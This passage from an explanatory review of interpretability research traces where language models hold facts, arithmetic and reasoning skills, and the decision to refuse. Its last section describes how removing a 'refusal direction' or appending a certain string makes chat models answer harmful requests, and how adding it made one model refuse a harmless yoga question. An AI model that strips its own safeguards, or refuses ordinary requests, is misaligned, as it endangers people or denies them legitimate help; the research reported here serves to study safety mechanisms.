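Causal tracing has a similar problem. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) describe a tool for exploring facts and edits, which they used to trace the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL. The peak was at layer 16 for the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". For the Space Needle, two wordings gave peaks at layers 18 and 14.

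These are a few hand-picked examples, and Benz and colleagues note that the peaks tended to fall in a similar region. The results are therefore compatible with a band of layers, but they count against choosing one layer from one prompt. Wording can also give the model another way to reach the answer. Both Space Needle prompts contained the phrase "in downtown", and "Seattle" was among the model's ten most likely words as early as layers 2 and 3. When the researchers moved "downtown" to an earlier part of the sentence, "Seattle" no longer appeared that early. The early prediction probably came from an association between "downtown" and Seattle, independent of anything the model had stored about the Space Needle.

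The components a model needs to recall a fact also depend on the format of the question. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, compared formats such as open questions, multiple choice and judging a statement true or false. In four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, they trained a mask for each combination of fact and format. The mask selected neurons and attention heads whose removal would impair recall of that fact in that format without affecting other facts or formats. In OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, removing the components selected for countries' official languages lowered accuracy by 29% to 89% in the target format and by no more than 8% elsewhere.

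Training rewards the mask for separating the formats, so the mask avoids any component that all of them need. The mask can therefore show that some components serve only one format, but it can't rule out a shared core. Watching a model learn gives better evidence. Elhelo and colleagues tested 105 versions of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model, saved at different stages of training. They looked for cases where the model could already retrieve a fact in one format and was competent in a second format. If both formats drew on one store, the model should have been able to retrieve the fact in the second format too. It couldn't in 47.9% of cases, and the figure for a 32-billion-parameter model was 50.3%.

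Removing the components for one format did less damage when the model could reason in writing before it answered. On questions about which country a landmark is in, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell by 20% to 72% when it answered directly and by 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. But removing the components for other formats did more damage when the model reasoned, which suggests that reasoning draws on components for several formats.

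### The layers that one fact needs

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) examines which layers must process a subject before a model can state a particular fact about it. Its example is completing "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German".

They first find the layer after which the subject needs no more processing. They take the vectors at the tokens of "Angela Merkel" after some layer and copy them unchanged into every higher layer, while the rest of the prompt is processed as usual. If the model still answers "German", it didn't need to process the name any further. The lowest layer that passes this test is the sufficient layer. In their illustration, it is layer 9.

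Some of the layers up to that point may have contributed nothing, and the researchers want a path that fails if any one of its layers is missing. They run a second prompt, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", and save its activations. They then feed Merkel's starting vectors directly into a higher layer and fill the skipped layers with the activations for Gates. The model still answers correctly when they jump to layer 4 but answers "English" when they jump to layer 5, so layer 4 becomes the first step of the path. From the output of layer 4, the longest jump that works goes to layer 8. The search continues until the subject needs no more processing or the path reaches layer 9.

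Hochman and colleagues did this in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 prompts per model that the model had completed correctly. The prompts came from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual statements. To look for backup paths, they repeated the search without requiring it to end by the sufficient layer. The table numbers layers from 0 and leaves out the token's starting vector, which the paper counts as a step.

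| | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen3 8B (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean sufficient layer | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Mean number of layers in the main path | 4.91 | 6.97 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different working path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Mean last layer of the different path | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Mean number of layers in the different path | 8.47 | 9.47 |

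In both models, the subject usually passes through several layers before the model can give the answer. The paper's title calls the process non-contiguous, but that describes Qwen better than Llama. In Llama, two thirds of the main paths use every layer up to the last one they need.

The experiment doesn't quite establish Hochman and colleagues' interpretation that the fact itself is spread over several layers. By their own account, a layer on the path may extract the answer from its weights, prepare the subject's vector for extraction, or convert the result into a form the model can use. Retrieving a fact held in one layer's weights could still take five layers if the others have to combine "Angela" with "Merkel" and put the result into the right form.

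A sufficient layer of 5 also doesn't show that "German" is present at layer 5. The other positions continue to compute, so the model could copy Merkel's identity to the end of the prompt and look up the language there. A further test shows that information often doesn't leave the subject's position all at once. The researchers gave the later layers Merkel's finished vectors but filled all the earlier layers with activations for Gates. Llama then failed on 44.5% of prompts and Qwen on 56.1%. In those cases, the rest of the prompt must also have depended on the subject's vectors from earlier layers.

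The different working paths are the best evidence of redundancy, but they may not be identical copies of the fact. Two paths count as different if they differ in even one layer. In about a third of prompts, the researchers could join the beginning of the main path to the end of the other one and still get the right answer. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons (2023)* had earlier reported that separate sets of neurons hold the same fact and that the model needs only one set to be active, although each set may also serve other facts.

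It is unknown whether a model uses these deeper paths when it runs normally. Hochman and colleagues say the paths may be remnants of training that come into play only under intervention. The depth of the paths also depends on the method. When the researchers filled the skipped layers with Merkel's own earlier vectors instead of activations for Gates, the mean last layer of Llama's second path moved from 13.93 to 17.73, though the path's length hardly changed. Their search also probably misses some working paths, because it takes the longest available jump at each step and never backtracks. If models use the deeper paths as backups, this could help explain why factual recall can survive the removal of a layer.

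### Neurons for people and places

The strongest case for a precise location comes from Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. They looked for neurons that respond strongly and consistently to one person or place, whatever the prompt says about it. For 200 popular subjects in Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the best candidates were in layers 0 to 5. The candidate for Barack Obama was in layer 2, and most misspellings and rephrasings of the name led to the same neuron.

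Multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by −3 reduced the model's score for recalling facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, and left its score for Donald Trump at 0.996. Multiplying by −3 is a stronger intervention than ablation because it reverses the neuron's contribution instead of only removing it. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test of this kind.

The researchers also tried to supply a subject that the prompt didn't mention. They replaced the name in a question with "X", gave that position the average vector for many subjects, and activated one subject's neuron. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, a correct answer was among the model's top five words 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated another subject's neuron.

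An Obama neuron gives access to many facts about Obama, including his birthplace and spouse, without necessarily containing any of them. It may work like an index entry that later layers use to find the facts. This would fit the multi-layer paths, where early layers identify the subject and others add what the model knows about it. The effects were weaker in the other six models that Yona and colleagues tested, and even in Qwen2.5-7B about a third of the neurons failed the test.

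### Available early, readable late

Although the subject needs so few layers of processing, Gao (2026) reports in *MechLens* that the correct answer usually doesn't become visible soon afterwards. Gao tested Qwen2.5-7B with the logit lens, the usual name for Geva and colleagues' conversion of vectors to words, on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. For each question, Gao looked for the first layer at which the opening token of the correct answer entered the top ten. In 85.9% of cases, the token didn't enter the top ten before the last of the model's 28 layers.

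The path study measures when the vectors at the subject's tokens have had enough processing, whereas Gao's figure, which comes from the logit lens, shows when the answer ranks highly as the next word. Between these two points, attention has to carry information to the end of the prompt, and the model has to turn it into a word.

Barez and colleagues point out that the logit lens can also miss information in a format the output step can't decode. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that information can influence later layers without ever appearing as a top-ranked word.

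In an example from Benz and colleagues, causal tracing on GPT-2 XL pointed to layer 7 for the prompt "Elon Musk was born in". No word connected with South Africa entered the lens's top ten until layer 39, where "Cape" appeared in eighth place. "South" reached first place at layer 42. Restoring the clean activation at layer 7 could help the model recover the answer, although the lens showed no sign of it until more than 30 layers later.

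The 85.9% figure is also hard to take at face value. Gao's method assigns an answer to the final layer if it doesn't enter the top ten at any earlier layer. This group, labelled "final / never" in the results table, therefore combines answers that enter the top ten only at the final layer with answers that never enter it.

The second group could be large. On the benchmark's multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B preferred the true answer for only 22% of questions, or about 181 of the 817. Even if all 181 were among the 702 "late" cases, the model would have got at least 521 of those cases wrong. It may store the right answer to some of these questions and still favour a popular misconception, but it may not hold the right answer to the rest in any layer. The measure also ranks only the first token of the reference answer, which reveals little about the fact if it is a word like "The" or "No".

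Gao's control experiment shows that a model's answers can count as late because the model can't do the task. When asked to label film reviews as positive or negative, Qwen gave only 0.5% of its answers late, which Gao takes as evidence that late appearance is specific to facts. But Pythia-6.9B and Gemma-7B couldn't do the task without examples, and all of their answers counted as late. Gao excluded those two models from the comparison for this reason, but the TruthfulQA results include questions the models answered wrongly.

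Gao also tried a learned conversion for each layer, which should reduce the format problem, and got almost the same figure, 85.7%. But a better conversion won't reveal the right answer if the model never favours it. Lack of knowledge can't explain everything either. Mistral-7B scored slightly lower than Qwen on the multiple-choice version, yet only 27% of its answers counted as late, and the share was 37.3% in the version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to follow instructions.

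Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, avoids part of this difficulty by looking for the answer that a model gives, right or wrong. Rana asked four instruction-trained models 2,256 questions with 62 possible answers and saved the vector at the end of each prompt. For each answer, such as "Argentina", Rana averaged the vectors for all the questions that a model answered that way and used the average as a reference point. A new question's answer counted as readable at a layer if the question's vector was closest to the reference point for the answer that the model went on to give.

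The share of readable answers jumped from 28% to 67% at layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, and from 32% to 71% at layer 15 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. To check that the method wasn't just detecting the output word, Rana removed the directions the models use to write the names of the answers. Removing them made almost no difference near the end of the network.

The models also appear to use this information. When a model had answered a question wrongly, Rana shifted the vector from the reference point for the wrong answer towards the one for the right answer. In layers before the jump, this corrected at most 1% of the answers. Nine tenths of the way through the network, it corrected 94% in Qwen and 97% in Llama, while random shifts of the same size produced the right answer 2% to 4% of the time. Such large shifts so close to the output may partly write the answer in directly. The sudden change at one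 layer is better evidence that the answer has reached the end of the prompt in a form the model can use. The change comes about eight layers before the end of the network in Qwen and much earlier in Llama.

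## Are skills held in different layers from facts?

Removing a single layer can ruin a model's mathematics while doing much less damage to its recall of facts. Some researchers take this as evidence that mathematical skill sits in a few layers and factual knowledge does not. But tests of mathematics and tests of recall also differ in length and scoring, and studies that use other tests find reasoning in other layers. The layers that matter most for mathematics seem to matter mainly for calculation. Calculation is the usual example of a skill, but it depends on a similar kind of weights to memorized text.

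### Removing one layer at a time

Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) make the clearest comparison between skills and facts in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*. They used four versions each of two open models, Qwen-2.5-7B (28 layers) and Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers): the base model, one trained to follow instructions, one trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, and one trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They set all the weights in each layer to zero, one layer at a time, so that the residual stream passed through that layer almost unchanged. They then tested each altered model on 1,000 grade-school word problems from GSM8K, 500 mathematics problems of varying difficulty from MATH500, and 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA.

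Removing layer 23 (counting from 0) reduced mathematical accuracy the most in the Qwen models, while removing layer 15 or 18 did so in the Llama models. These removals cut accuracy by 60% to 80%. On TriviaQA, the largest loss was between 10% and 30%, and no layer stood out. The same layers were critical for mathematics in all four variants of each family and at every level of difficulty. Nepal and colleagues conclude that the pattern forms in pre-training, when the model first learns from large amounts of text, and that later training leaves it in place.

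Removing those layers could hurt mathematics more than trivia even if the model doesn't store its mathematics there, because a written solution can fail at any step, whereas a trivia answer has only one thing to get right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing some layer lowers the chance of getting any single step right from 99% to 82%, whatever the task. A one-step answer then becomes 17% less likely to be right. The chance of getting an eight-step solution right falls from 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92 to 0.82⁸ ≈ 0.20, a relative loss of 78%. Both losses fall within the ranges that Nepal and colleagues observed.

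Two other features of the comparison favour TriviaQA. The researchers counted a trivia response as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in it, so a damaged model's response could be rambling and still count as correct. Facts may also survive the loss of one layer because of the redundant paths that Hochman and colleagues found. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) removes spans of neighbouring layers to look for factual knowledge, on the grounds that adjacent layers often complement each other.

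In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, the same team (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether accumulated errors explain the damage to mathematics. They gave models 200 short sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer. The models wrote no intermediate steps in which errors could accumulate. Removing layers near the middle of Llama still lowered accuracy substantially, and these were roughly the layers whose removal lowered GSM8K scores. Accumulated errors therefore don't explain all of the damage to arithmetic, though they may make it look larger in long solutions.

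The damaged models' written work also shows errors in arithmetic, although in these samples the models still chose the right operations. One problem asks how many hours Joy needs to read 120 pages if she reads 8 pages in 20 minutes. Without layer 23, Qwen correctly worked out that Joy reads 0.4 pages a minute and divided 120 by 0.4, but got 2,400 instead of 300. It then divided 2,400 by 60 and got 30. Without layer 15, Llama calculated 20/8 as 4 and 480/60 as 96.

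Layer 23 also matters for writing code. When Shrestha and colleagues removed it from Qwen, the model's code had far more unbalanced parentheses. Removing single layers usually did little harm to summaries of news articles, even though these are also long. The layer may support several kinds of exact work with symbols, where one wrong token spoils the result.

After retraining, other layers can take over some of this work. Shrestha and colleagues removed many layers at once, then retrained each smaller model on the original model's solutions. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 79.3% to 0.9% after the removal and rose to 51.5% after retraining. Qwen's fell from 89.4% to 2.1% and rose to 65.2%, but Mistral-7B, which originally scored 46.1%, reached only 11.3% after retraining.

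### Why studies disagree about where reasoning sits

The scoring method alone can change which layers seem to matter. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested them on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. When they compared the probabilities the model gave each possible answer, only the earliest layers mattered much. When the model had to write out its answers to the same questions, removing middle and deep layers also caused large drops in performance.

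This is a problem for the paper's conclusion that knowledge depends on shallow layers and reasoning on deeper ones. Song and colleagues scored their main tests of knowledge and retrieval by probability, but they scored GSM8K by written answers. This difference in scoring could produce the same contrast even if both abilities used the same layers. Their results on MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, fit this explanation. Removing a layer from Llama lowered accuracy by at most about 8 percentage points on MathQA, whereas some removals lowered it by 60 points on GSM8K.

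Even on GSM8K, "deeper" describes the results only loosely. The most damaging layers to remove from Qwen3-8B included 6, 23 and 35, while in Llama, removing shallow and middle layers did the most damage. Layer 35 is the last layer in Qwen3-8B, so removing it may garble the output on any task.

*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri et al., 2025) reports a double dissociation in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, meaning that damage to one set of components harms only one ability and damage to another set harms only the other. Disabling the components linked to recall lowered accuracy by 15% on recall and 2% on reasoning. Disabling the components linked to reasoning lowered it by 3% on recall and 14% on reasoning. Disabling the same number of random components lowered accuracy by about 2% on each. In principle, a double dissociation is good evidence for separate mechanisms,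 because it can't be explained by one task being more fragile than the other.

The experiment is too small to be strong evidence. It used 30 prompts of each kind, so a 14% drop is about four questions. The locations are also inconsistent. The text places reasoning in layers 17 to 27, but the table of consistently specialized layers lists only layers 1, 2 and 18 for reasoning, and assigns layers 17, 19 and 25 to recall. Nepal and colleagues found that Qwen models could not write coherent text without layer 1, so a 3% loss on recall is hard to explain if the intervention completely switched off all the listed layers, including layer 1.

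The study's reasoning prompts also tested skills other than calculation. Some were puzzles in which the model must infer the grammar of an unfamiliar language, and others were questions such as which continent Paris is in, given that Paris is the capital of France and France is in Europe. The researchers first chose components by how much their behavior differed between the two kinds of prompt. But prompts with different wording produce different activations even when the model solves them in the same way.

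Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, studied models that take images as well as text. They looked for where a model uses visual information by swapping the activations for one image with those for a nearly identical image and checking whether the answer changed. They located reasoning by skipping one layer at a time while the model solved text problems from GSM8K and MATH500. They found vision in the early and middle layers and reasoning in the last third. The contrast between vision and reasoning is less certain than the result for mathematics alone, because they used a different method for each ability.

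| Study | Model | Test of reasoning | Layers that mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepal and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B | Written mathematics | 23 of 28 |
| Nepal and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Written mathematics | 15 and 18 of 32 |
| Song and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Written mathematics | 6, 23 and 35 of 36 |
| Song and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Written mathematics | Shallow to middle |
| Fartale and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Puzzles and short inferences | 1, 2 and 18 (table) or 17 to 27 (text) |
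| Li and colleagues | Vision-language models | Written mathematics | Last third |

Some of the disagreement comes from studying different models. The layer linked to mathematics in a 28-layer Qwen model, layer 23, is in the last third of the network, while those in Llama, layers 15 and 18, are in the middle third. Model families also differ in how cleanly their attention heads separate by role. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted heads by their roles in logic problems, such as retrieving a stated fact or passing information on. Removing the heads for each role damaged Qwen3's performance in a distinct way, but the roles did not separate cleanly in Llama 3.1.

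"Reasoning" also covers several operations, which may happen in different layers. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that abstract reasoning happens in the middle layers, where models turn particular words into representations of a general rule. A model could identify the rule there and still need later layers to carry out a calculation. If so, the results from Nepal and colleagues would concern the calculation.

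### Tasks and modes as directions

A skill may be easier to identify with a direction in the activations than with a layer. Todd and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, gave models prompts containing a few examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites. They found a small number of attention heads, mainly in the middle layers, whose outputs carried information about which task the examples showed. They called the sum of those heads' average outputs a function vector. Adding it to the activations for a prompt with no examples often made the model perform the task.

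In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt found that learning a task from examples in the prompt depended more on these heads than on induction heads, which copy patterns from earlier in the text. This was especially true in larger models.

One task in the original study was naming a country's capital. A single vector for that task works for many countries, so it can't plausibly contain all the capitals. It seems to select an operation that other parts of the model carry out. Function vectors are therefore better evidence about where a model represents the current task than about where it stores the ability to do it.

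Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for one direction that governs whether a model reasons or recalls, in four families of models with seven to nine billion parameters. They computed it like other steering directions, by contrasting reasoning-heavy questions, such as mathematics problems, with memory-heavy ones, such as simple factual questions. They used GPT-4o to score each question in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 0 for pure memory to 1 for pure reasoning.

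In the middle layers, the two kinds of question mostly fell on opposite sides of a boundary. Coding problems, which need both abilities, fell near the boundary. The rank correlation between a question's position along the direction and GPT-4o's score was 0.84 in Llama3-8B and 0.75 in Mistral-7B.

Gains from steering varied across models and tests. Steering Llama3-8B towards reasoning raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 49.0% to 53.1%, and on the reasoning-heavy part of MMLU-Pro from 24.2% to 33.5%. Steering it in the opposite direction raised its accuracy on the memory-heavy part from 41.1% to 48.3%. Gemma2-9B gained 15.5 points on reasoning-heavy MMLU-Pro questions, but Mistral gained only 0.9 and did not improve on a multilingual mathematics test.

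Suppressing the direction hurt performance more on GSM-Symbolic, a set of GSM8K problems rewritten with different numbers, than on the original problems. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models had seen some of the originals in training and could partly answer them from memory. If so, the direction is involved in handling new problems and doesn't only mark a question as mathematical.

Another of their tests gives much weaker evidence. They picked 184 questions that Llama3-8B had answered wrongly and whose position along the direction did not match GPT-4o's score. Steering raised accuracy from 0% to 21%. Accuracy could not fall below its starting point of 0%, and many MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so even changing the answers at random would correct some of them.

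*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) reports that a single direction in Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, separated 200 mathematics problems from 200 factual questions of similar length with 99.75% accuracy. But a classifier that saw only which words each question contained was 96% accurate, so the separation alone could reflect vocabulary. Hong and colleagues' results partly answer this objection, because their direction separated questions in both English and Chinese and across several subjects, which shared vocabulary can't easily explain.

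Nabi then compared the base model with a version that someone else had trained further by reinforcement learning. A new probe still separated the questions perfectly, but it used a different direction. The cosine similarity between the old and new directions averaged about 0.45, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. So a direction measured before further training may not be the right one afterwards, even though Nepal and colleagues found that the critical layers stayed the same. Jin and Harrasse, one of whom is a co-author of Hong's, list whether the original finding extends to larger models and longer reasoning as open questions in their talk *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*.

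### Memorized text and the curvature of the loss

These directions describe activations and don't show which weights a skill depends on. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) examined the weights themselves in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. The loss is the prediction error that training reduces. Its curvature along a direction in the weights describes how sharply the loss rises when the weights move that way.

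The loss on a memorized passage curves sharply along some directions in weight space, so a small change to the weights in those directions makes the model lose the passage. Different passages depend on different directions, so when curvature is averaged over a large body of text, a direction used by only one passage looks nearly flat, while one used by many texts remains curved. Sorting directions by average curvature should therefore separate what many inputs share from what only a few use.

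To do this for a weight matrix W, the researchers recorded the activations entering it and the gradients at its output. The main patterns in the activations give a set of vectors vⱼ with strengths μⱼ, and the main patterns in the gradients give vectors uᵢ with strengths λᵢ. They then rewrote the matrix as

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ,

and estimated the curvature belonging to each piece as λᵢμⱼ. Starting with the most curved pieces, they kept enough to account for 60% of the total curvature and deleted the rest. They did this in the MLPs of layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo-2-7B, which has 32 layers.

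| What the test requires | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

Mathematical performance fell more than factual recall, and logical reasoning hardly fell. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions dropped from 23.4% to 15.8%, but accuracy on its computer science questions stayed at about 26%. In one GSM8K problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original model but added 20 + 80 + 160 to get 220 instead of 260. As in the samples from Nepal and colleagues, the model could still set out a solution but made arithmetic errors.

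The edited model did almost as well as before on common relations, such as a country's largest city, but its accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%. Common facts may be stored in the more widely shared directions, or the model may have more ways to retrieve them.

Merullo and colleagues chose layers 23 to 25 because editing them suppressed memorized passages well, so the experiment doesn't show that models keep arithmetic there. It also doesn't show that a model memorizes its sums. Most text contains no arithmetic, so a compact and fully general circuit for addition would also look flat on average. The researchers accept that the deleted directions may contain precise structure of this kind.

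### Is arithmetic a store of remembered cases?

Models sometimes answer mathematics questions by recalling the answer instead of calculating it. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) studied Qwen2.5-Math on benchmark problems whose answers had apparently leaked into its training data. Resetting layers 18 to 20 cut accuracy from 88% to 72%, and the paper identifies these layers as where the model mainly retrieves the leaked answers. Llama and OLMo models showed no sign of this retrieval in their middle layers. Researchers who use a well-known benchmark to look for reasoning layers in Qwen could therefore mistake some recall for reasoning.

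One of the tests Merullo and colleagues used involves adding and subtracting two two-digit numbers. There are only 16,200 such problems, few enough to memorize. But there are about half a million additions of two whole numbers with a total below 1,000, and a model is unlikely to have seen all of them often enough to remember each one.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Hidden Reasoning Process of Large Language Models by Misleading Them*, tested for a reusable procedure by training models on false arithmetic, which avoids the problem of leaked answers. In one version, a + b meant a + b + 5, so 4 + 6 became 15. The training data contained sums but no word problems, and the models were then tested on word problems that they had to answer immediately. Models with three to eight billion parameters largely applied the false rules to these problems. When the researchers redefined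 the digits instead of the operations, accuracy under the new rules was generally above 80%.

This is good evidence that word problems and bare sums use the same calculation, since a model that stored each type of word problem separately would have kept giving ordinary answers. Harder rules carried over to word problems less well. When a + b meant a² + b, accuracy was 20 points lower on word problems than on sums in an eight-billion-parameter Llama, and 62 points lower in a three-billion-parameter one.

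The researchers also froze some layers of Phi-3-4B during this training. When they froze many of the deep layers, the model still learned the false sums but could not apply them to word problems, and the gap in accuracy between the sums and the word problems reached 80 points. When they froze shallow layers, the gap never exceeded 15 points. The shallow layers can apparently learn the new answers in a form tied to how the sums are written.

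None of this shows how the common calculation works. On one account, models use a "bag of heuristics". *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) attributes this account to earlier work by Nikankin and colleagues. On this account, individual neurons respond when the result falls in a certain range or leaves a certain remainder, and they raise the scores of the answers that fit, but no neuron adds the two numbers. For example, a neuron for results between 140 and 160 and another for results ending in 3 would together favour 143 and 153, and other neurons would narrow this to one answer. On rival accounts, models use geometric representations of numbers or combine a rough estimate with a separate exact calculation.

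Naganna and colleagues looked for such neurons in three Llama-3 models, using sums written in symbols, in Python code and as word problems. They searched the eight-billion-parameter model from layer 16 upwards, the point at which a probe could first read the answer reliably. Layer 16 is close to layers 15 and 18, the layers critical for mathematics in the similar Llama-3.1-8B. The most important neurons overlapped across all three formats, especially the top 50 to 100 in each layer.

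They then took problems that a model solved in one format and failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. They conclude that the failures came from the state of a shared circuit, not from a separate circuit for each format. But the successful run had already computed the same answer, so the copied activations may have supplied that answer without repairing the calculation.

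The heuristic account, if right, would help explain why arithmetic behaves like a skill in some experiments and like memory in others. Partial rules can combine to handle sums the model has never seen, in any format. But each rule applies to few inputs and seldom matters in ordinary text, so its weights would look nearly as flat on average as those that hold a memorized passage.

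## Where is the decision to refuse made?

Refusal is one of the most closely studied dispositions, partly because it is easy to detect. A chat model that declines a request usually opens with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", so its first word often shows whether it is refusing. In 2024, researchers reported that refusal depends on a single direction in the residual stream. Later experiments suggest that several steps underlie that direction. A model seems to detect harm in a request before the refusal is determined, and layers closer to the output still affect what it writes.

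### A single refusal direction

Researchers compute a refusal direction like other steering directions, as the average activation on requests that a model refuses minus the average on requests that it accepts. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, which is nearly the same comparison because chat models refuse most harmful requests. They computed this difference in every layer, at each token that the chat format places between the user's message and the reply, and kept the direction that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts.

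The researchers tested the chosen direction in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing it made the models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". In the largest model of each family, removing the direction changed scores on MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (arithmetic) by at most 1.5 points, so these abilities hardly depend on it.

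Arditi and colleagues concluded that a single direction mediates refusal. But they removed it from every layer and token position at once, so the experiment doesn't show which layers matter. It also leaves open what the direction represents, because the two sets of prompts they compared differed in harmfulness as well as in how the model responded. They acknowledge that the direction could represent harm or danger, and describe the paper as closer to an existence proof than a careful study of it.

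In Qwen 1.8B, the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction at the last token of the prompt normally attended to the user's request. Adding a string of text that stops the model from refusing shifted their attention to that string and reduced their contribution. Attention heads therefore seem to carry information about the request to the end of the prompt, much as other heads do with facts. This test covered only one model and one string.

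### The layers that refusal depends on

An experimenter can find out which layers matter by removing the refusal direction from one layer at a time. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, did this in models that attach a speech front end to an existing text model. They used 588 pairs of harmful and harmless spoken requests to investigate whether refusals come from the front end or the text model.

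Their measure is the logarithm of the ratio between the total probability of first words that begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", and that of first words that begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure". A value of zero means the two are equally likely. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, whose text model has 28 layers, the average for harmful requests was 6.85, meaning refusing openers were roughly 900 times as likely as compliant ones.

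| Where Foo and Lee removed the direction | Change in the measure |
|---|---|
| Output of the speech front end | −0.01 |
| Layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 |

The effect begins at layer 14, peaks at layer 17 and is still about half its maximum at layer 26. At layer 16, a direction computed from written versions of the requests had 99% of the effect of one computed from speech, so the audio model apparently inherits its refusals from the text model.

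Part of the effect comes from wording. The harmful requests were ordinary commands, but the harmless ones came from templates, so the direction also captured a difference in style. When Foo and Lee recomputed it with naturally written harmless prompts, the effect fell from −7.10 to −1.79 at layer 16 and was −0.03 at layer 8. The effect is still larger in the middle layers than in the early ones, but the original numbers overstate how much refusal depends on this direction, and the position of the peak is less certain.

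The direction already separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly at layer 8, but removing it there had little effect. Later layers may have restored what was removed. Removing the directions from layers 8 to 15 together had a large effect (−6.01), but this range includes layer 15, which has a large effect by itself.

Foo and Lee say that they have not located where refusal is computed. If a model writes the refusal signal over many layers and reads it over many others, removing the signal should do the most damage after most of the writing and before much of the reading. A peak at layer 17 may mark only that point.

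A change in the first word also doesn't guarantee a change in the answer. Removing the direction lowered the first-word measure by similar amounts in three audio models, but it turned 75% of refusals into harmful answers in Qwen2.5-Omni, only 10% in Ultravox and none in DeSTA. Ultravox and DeSTA had leaned more strongly towards refusal to begin with.

Evidence about storage requires changing the weights. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) used two pairs of models with matching architectures, where one model in each pair had received extra safety training. They copied parts of the safety-trained model's weights into the other model and counted refusals on up to 30 harmful prompts per benchmark, all of which the safety-trained model had refused and the other had answered.

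In the pair based on Qwen, copying all the MLP weights produced 19, 17 and 27 refusals on the three benchmarks, while copying all the attention weights produced 5, 2 and 10. In the Llama pair, the figures were 21, 4 and 17 for MLPs, and 5, 0 and 0 for attention. MLPs hold several times as many parameters as attention in these models, so copying them may have produced more refusals simply because it transferred more of the changes made by safety training.

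The researchers then copied MLP weights in blocks of four layers, starting with whichever block restored the most refusals. In all six searches, that was layers 8 to 11. In five of the six, adding another block at some point lowered the number of refusals, so the blocks' effects did not simply add up. Coarser transplants, which moved attention and MLP weights together, gave different results in the two pairs. In the Llama pair, nearly all the effect came from the first half of the network, while in the Qwen pair the second half did at least as well as the first on every benchmark.

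Layers 8 to 11 come before the layers where removing the refusal direction has the largest effect in Qwen2.5-Omni. The two findings are compatible if weights in the earlier layers help produce a signal that later layers use. This would be another case of storage in one place and control in another, though the evidence comes from different models.

### Recognising harm without refusing

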